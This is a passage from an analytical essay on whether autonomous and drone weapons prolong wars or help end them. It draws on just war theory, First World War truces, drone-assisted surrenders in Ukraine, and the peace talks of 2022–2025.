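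There is some evidence for the first half of this prediction. Faisal Shahzad, who tried to set off a car bomb in New York's Times Square in 2010, told a court that American drone strikes were among his reasons. But al-Qaeda had attacked American civilians long before the United States sent armed drones after it, and the drone pilots in Kherson hunted civilians although there were plenty of Ukrainian soldiers to attack. Since armies and militants target civilians even when there are soldiers they could attack, it will be difficult to tell how much the use of machines increases such attacks.

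Attacking civilians is also unlikely to end the war. In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape studied the major bombing campaigns of the 20th century and found that punishing civilians rarely made a government give in. Gartzke credits the atomic bombs with Japan's surrender in 1945, but historians still disagree about how much the Soviet attack on Japanese forces that week contributed. If Pape is right, a commander who attacked civilians would be committing a crime that probably would not force a surrender, but he might still do it, since earlier commanders did.

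### A war that is never too costly to continue

Philosophers ask when governments ought to stop fighting. Darrel Moellendorf named this part of just war theory *jus ex bello* in 2008. He argued that having a good reason to start a war does not settle whether it is right to continue. A defensive war can become wrong to prolong once it has little chance of success, and a war that began unjustly can acquire a just purpose, such as protecting people who would be massacred after a sudden withdrawal. In *The Challenge of Autonomous Weapons for War Termination*, Tragbar summarises Moellendorf's test as requiring a government to end a war when the moral costs it expects from continuing are out of proportion to the war's aims.

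Suppose that freeing a province would justify 10,000 deaths, and that each offensive will probably cause 4,000. After two failed offensives, 8,000 people are dead. A third would bring the total to 12,000, so a government that counts all the deaths should not launch it. If the government counts only future deaths, it may keep launching offensives, because each looks proportionate by itself. Philosophers disagree about which way of counting is right.

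If both armies consisted of machines and an offensive killed nobody, neither way of counting would ever give the government a reason to stop. Tragbar argues that "clean" warfare leads to this situation. Even if autonomous weapons are as precise as their supporters hope, their use over time separates the war from its moral consequences. The war then lasts as long as a government can find and afford the weapons, and only economically strong countries may be able to fight this way.

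The argument is most persuasive for machines that destroy only other machines. Autonomous weapons that kill enemy soldiers or bystanders still do moral harm, even if none of the dead come from the country that sent them. A government may find that harm easier to ignore, but that is a fault in the government rather than in Moellendorf's test. Spending also matters morally, because money spent on drones cannot be spent on hospitals. And what states can afford has always affected how long wars last, so Tragbar is describing a change of degree.

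*The Automation of Authority* quotes a stronger claim by the philosopher Heather Roff. She holds that even a clearly defensive war fails the test of proportionality if the defender knowingly plans to use lethal autonomous systems, because of how they are likely to affect efforts to end it. This seems too strong, since a small country might have no other way to resist a large invader, and nobody knows how much longer the war would last. Wood (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War*, argues almost the opposite, that these weapons give governments alternatives to full-scale war and so open ways to secure peace.

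### Truces between soldiers

People can also pause the fighting without waiting for their governments. On Christmas Eve 1914, German soldiers on parts of the Western Front lit candles along their trenches and sang carols, and British soldiers sang back. The next day thousands of men met between the lines, swapped food and buttons, and buried their dead. In some places the truce lasted into the new year. Commanders forbade further truces, and the war went on for almost four more years.

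An unspoken arrangement called "live and let live" is less famous but probably saved more lives. The sociologist Tony Ashworth described it in *Trench Warfare 1914–1918* (1980). Gunners shelled the same spot at the same hour every day so that the enemy could keep out of the way, and patrols pretended not to see each other. Any unit that attacked in earnest could expect the same in return. Ashworth estimated that the arrangement occurred in about a third of the British army's tours in the trenches. Generals undermined it by ordering raids, which soldiers could not easily fake because headquarters wanted prisoners or other proof.

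A machine could follow a rule like this. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used Ashworth's research in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), a book about tournaments in which computer programs could cooperate with or betray each other. The winner was a very simple program called Tit for Tat, which cooperated first and then copied its opponent's last move. Two armies could set their weapons to hold fire for as long as the other side did.

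The men in the trenches, however, did this against their commanders' wishes. A weapon would do it only if a commander had chosen that setting. The language models in Payne's games never made a concession, which gives little reason to expect AI to propose a truce unprompted. Autonomous weapons would therefore remove a kind of restraint that soldiers created for themselves. More people would die during a war as a result, but the war might not last longer, because neither the Christmas truce nor the quiet trenches noticeably hastened peace.

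### Surrendering to a machine

Mass surrender can do more than truces to end a war. In *The Pity of War* (1998), the historian Niall Ferguson argued that Germany lost on the Western Front in 1918 largely because its soldiers began to surrender in large numbers. An army of machines would not become demoralised and surrender in this way. Its government could still switch it off, but soldiers could no longer end the war by refusing to fight.

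People who face the machines also need a way to surrender, because a soldier who expects to die whatever he does has no reason to stop fighting. Ukraine's military tried to provide one in late 2022, when it published instructions for Russian soldiers on how to surrender to a drone. This was months before Ruslan Anitin improvised his surrender near Bakhmut.

In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that it had taken prisoners in the Kharkiv region using only drones and ground robots. By its account, a robot carrying explosives blew up at a Russian position. When a second robot approached, the surviving soldiers held up a cardboard sign to show they wanted to surrender, and drones guided them to Ukrainian lines. The brigade said it had lost nobody. Ukrainian infantry attacking the same position would have risked their lives, and might have thrown in grenades before the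 soldiers inside could surrender.

These cases show that a machine can take prisoners without a soldier beside it, provided that someone is watching the video. People also steered these machines, so the cases are not evidence that an autonomous weapon would have recognised the sign. Such captures may help diplomacy as well as the prisoners, since exchanging captives is often the only thing warring governments can agree on.

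### Fewer dead to avenge

Casualties can prolong a war as well as shorten it. Leaders find it hard to accept poor terms after telling thousands of families that their sons died for victory. In *War and Punishment* (2000), the political scientist Hein Goemans argued that Germany's leaders raised their demands during the First World War as their prospects worsened, because they feared a revolution if a people who had suffered so much received nothing for it. If Germany had mostly lost machines, its leaders would have had fewer deaths to justify and could have accepted worse terms.

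This is a serious argument against the claim that machines make wars harder to end, but it works best when both sides lose machines. If one side sends machines and the other sends soldiers, only the first has fewer dead to avenge. The second may be angrier because it cannot hit back at the people who killed its soldiers. There seems to be no research on whether the desire to avenge the dead or the wish to avoid more deaths has the larger effect on how long wars last.

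### Reconciliation after machine killing

Former enemies may take decades to trust each other again. Arnott (2017), in *A Jus Post Bellum Analysis of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, argues that the debate over these weapons has neglected their effect on securing peace. He examines the importance of human interaction and of moral repair, which means rebuilding trust after a wrong, usually by admitting it and making amends. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, for example, offered amnesty to people who fully disclosed their political crimes under apartheid, and some of them revealed where they had buried their victims. An autonomous weapon cannot confess, and the officer who activated it may not know whom it killed or be able to tell a family why their son died.

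Anonymous killing is much older than autonomous weapons, however. Gunners who never saw their victims killed most of the soldiers who died on the Western Front. Few survivors of the air raids that devastated Coventry and Dresden could have named a member of the bomber crews, yet the two cities became partners in 1959.

Knowing who gave the order is also not enough. Iranians know which captain commanded the *Vincennes* when it shot down their airliner in 1988. The United States later gave him a medal for his service, and in 1996 it agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability. An admission of fault was still missing, and a government could make one for a machine's mistake as easily as for a captain's.

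A weapon's records might even help, since they could give a family the time and place of an attack, the image that the software matched to its target profile, and the name of the person who activated the weapon. Few families of men killed by shellfire have learned as much. A peace agreement could require both sides to hand over such records, though armies seldom volunteer evidence against themselves. The records may also be incomplete, as the drones in the Ukrainian trial near Bakhmut sent back no video.

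### Ukraine as a partial test

The war in Ukraine is the best available example of a war fought largely with unmanned weapons, and its casualties have been heavy. Most of the drones have human pilots, and they have mainly changed how soldiers die. In March 2025 Roman Kostenko, a Ukrainian member of parliament, told The New York Times that drones caused about 70% of the casualties on both sides. CSIS estimated in January 2026 that Russia had suffered nearly 1.2 million casualties, including as many as 325,000 dead, and Ukraine 500,000 to 600,000.

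Such losses have not forced a settlement, as they might have if soldiers' deaths reliably pushed leaders towards one. The two sides held talks in Belarus and Turkey in early 2022, without success. That October, Ukraine refused to resume them because it feared that Russia wanted time to conscript soldiers and replenish its supplies. Russian sources later confirmed this, according to *Words of War*. Direct talks began again in Istanbul in May 2025. Three rounds by late July produced large exchanges of prisoners and bodies but no ceasefire. A meeting between Presidents Trump and Putin in Alaska that August did not produce one either, and the fighting was still going on in September 2026.

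Min (2025), in *Could a U.S. Peace Initiative Backfire in Ukraine?*, warned that American pressure would bring the two sides to the table without ending the war. He wanted talks to wait until one side had undeniably shown its superiority. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *In Ukraine and Elsewhere, Is Third-Party Diplomacy Helpful in Ending Wars?* (2025) adds that a ceasefire imposed at that point would probably have needed massive outside involvement to survive. The failure of the talks in 2025 fits Min's theory. But the exchanges brought thousands of prisoners home, and following his advice to wait would have delayed their return.

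Drones may have prolonged the war by preventing either army from advancing quickly, an effect that has little to do with saving soldiers. They watch the front constantly and attack vehicles and men that try to cross open ground. If clear trends on the battlefield help to bring about peace, a weapon that keeps the front from moving delays it. Machine guns and artillery had much the same effect in the First World War.

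Nobody can say how much drones, let alone autonomy, have prolonged the war. Ukraine is fighting for its survival as a state and doubts that Russia would honour an agreement. Western weapons and money have helped Ukraine keep fighting, while oil revenue has helped Russia pay its soldiers. Russia's nuclear weapons have discouraged other countries from joining the fight. Any of these could have produced a long war without drones, and there is no similar war without drones to compare it with. Researchers could learn more by extending Min's daily records beyond 2003 and counting the people and machines each side lost before every round of talks.
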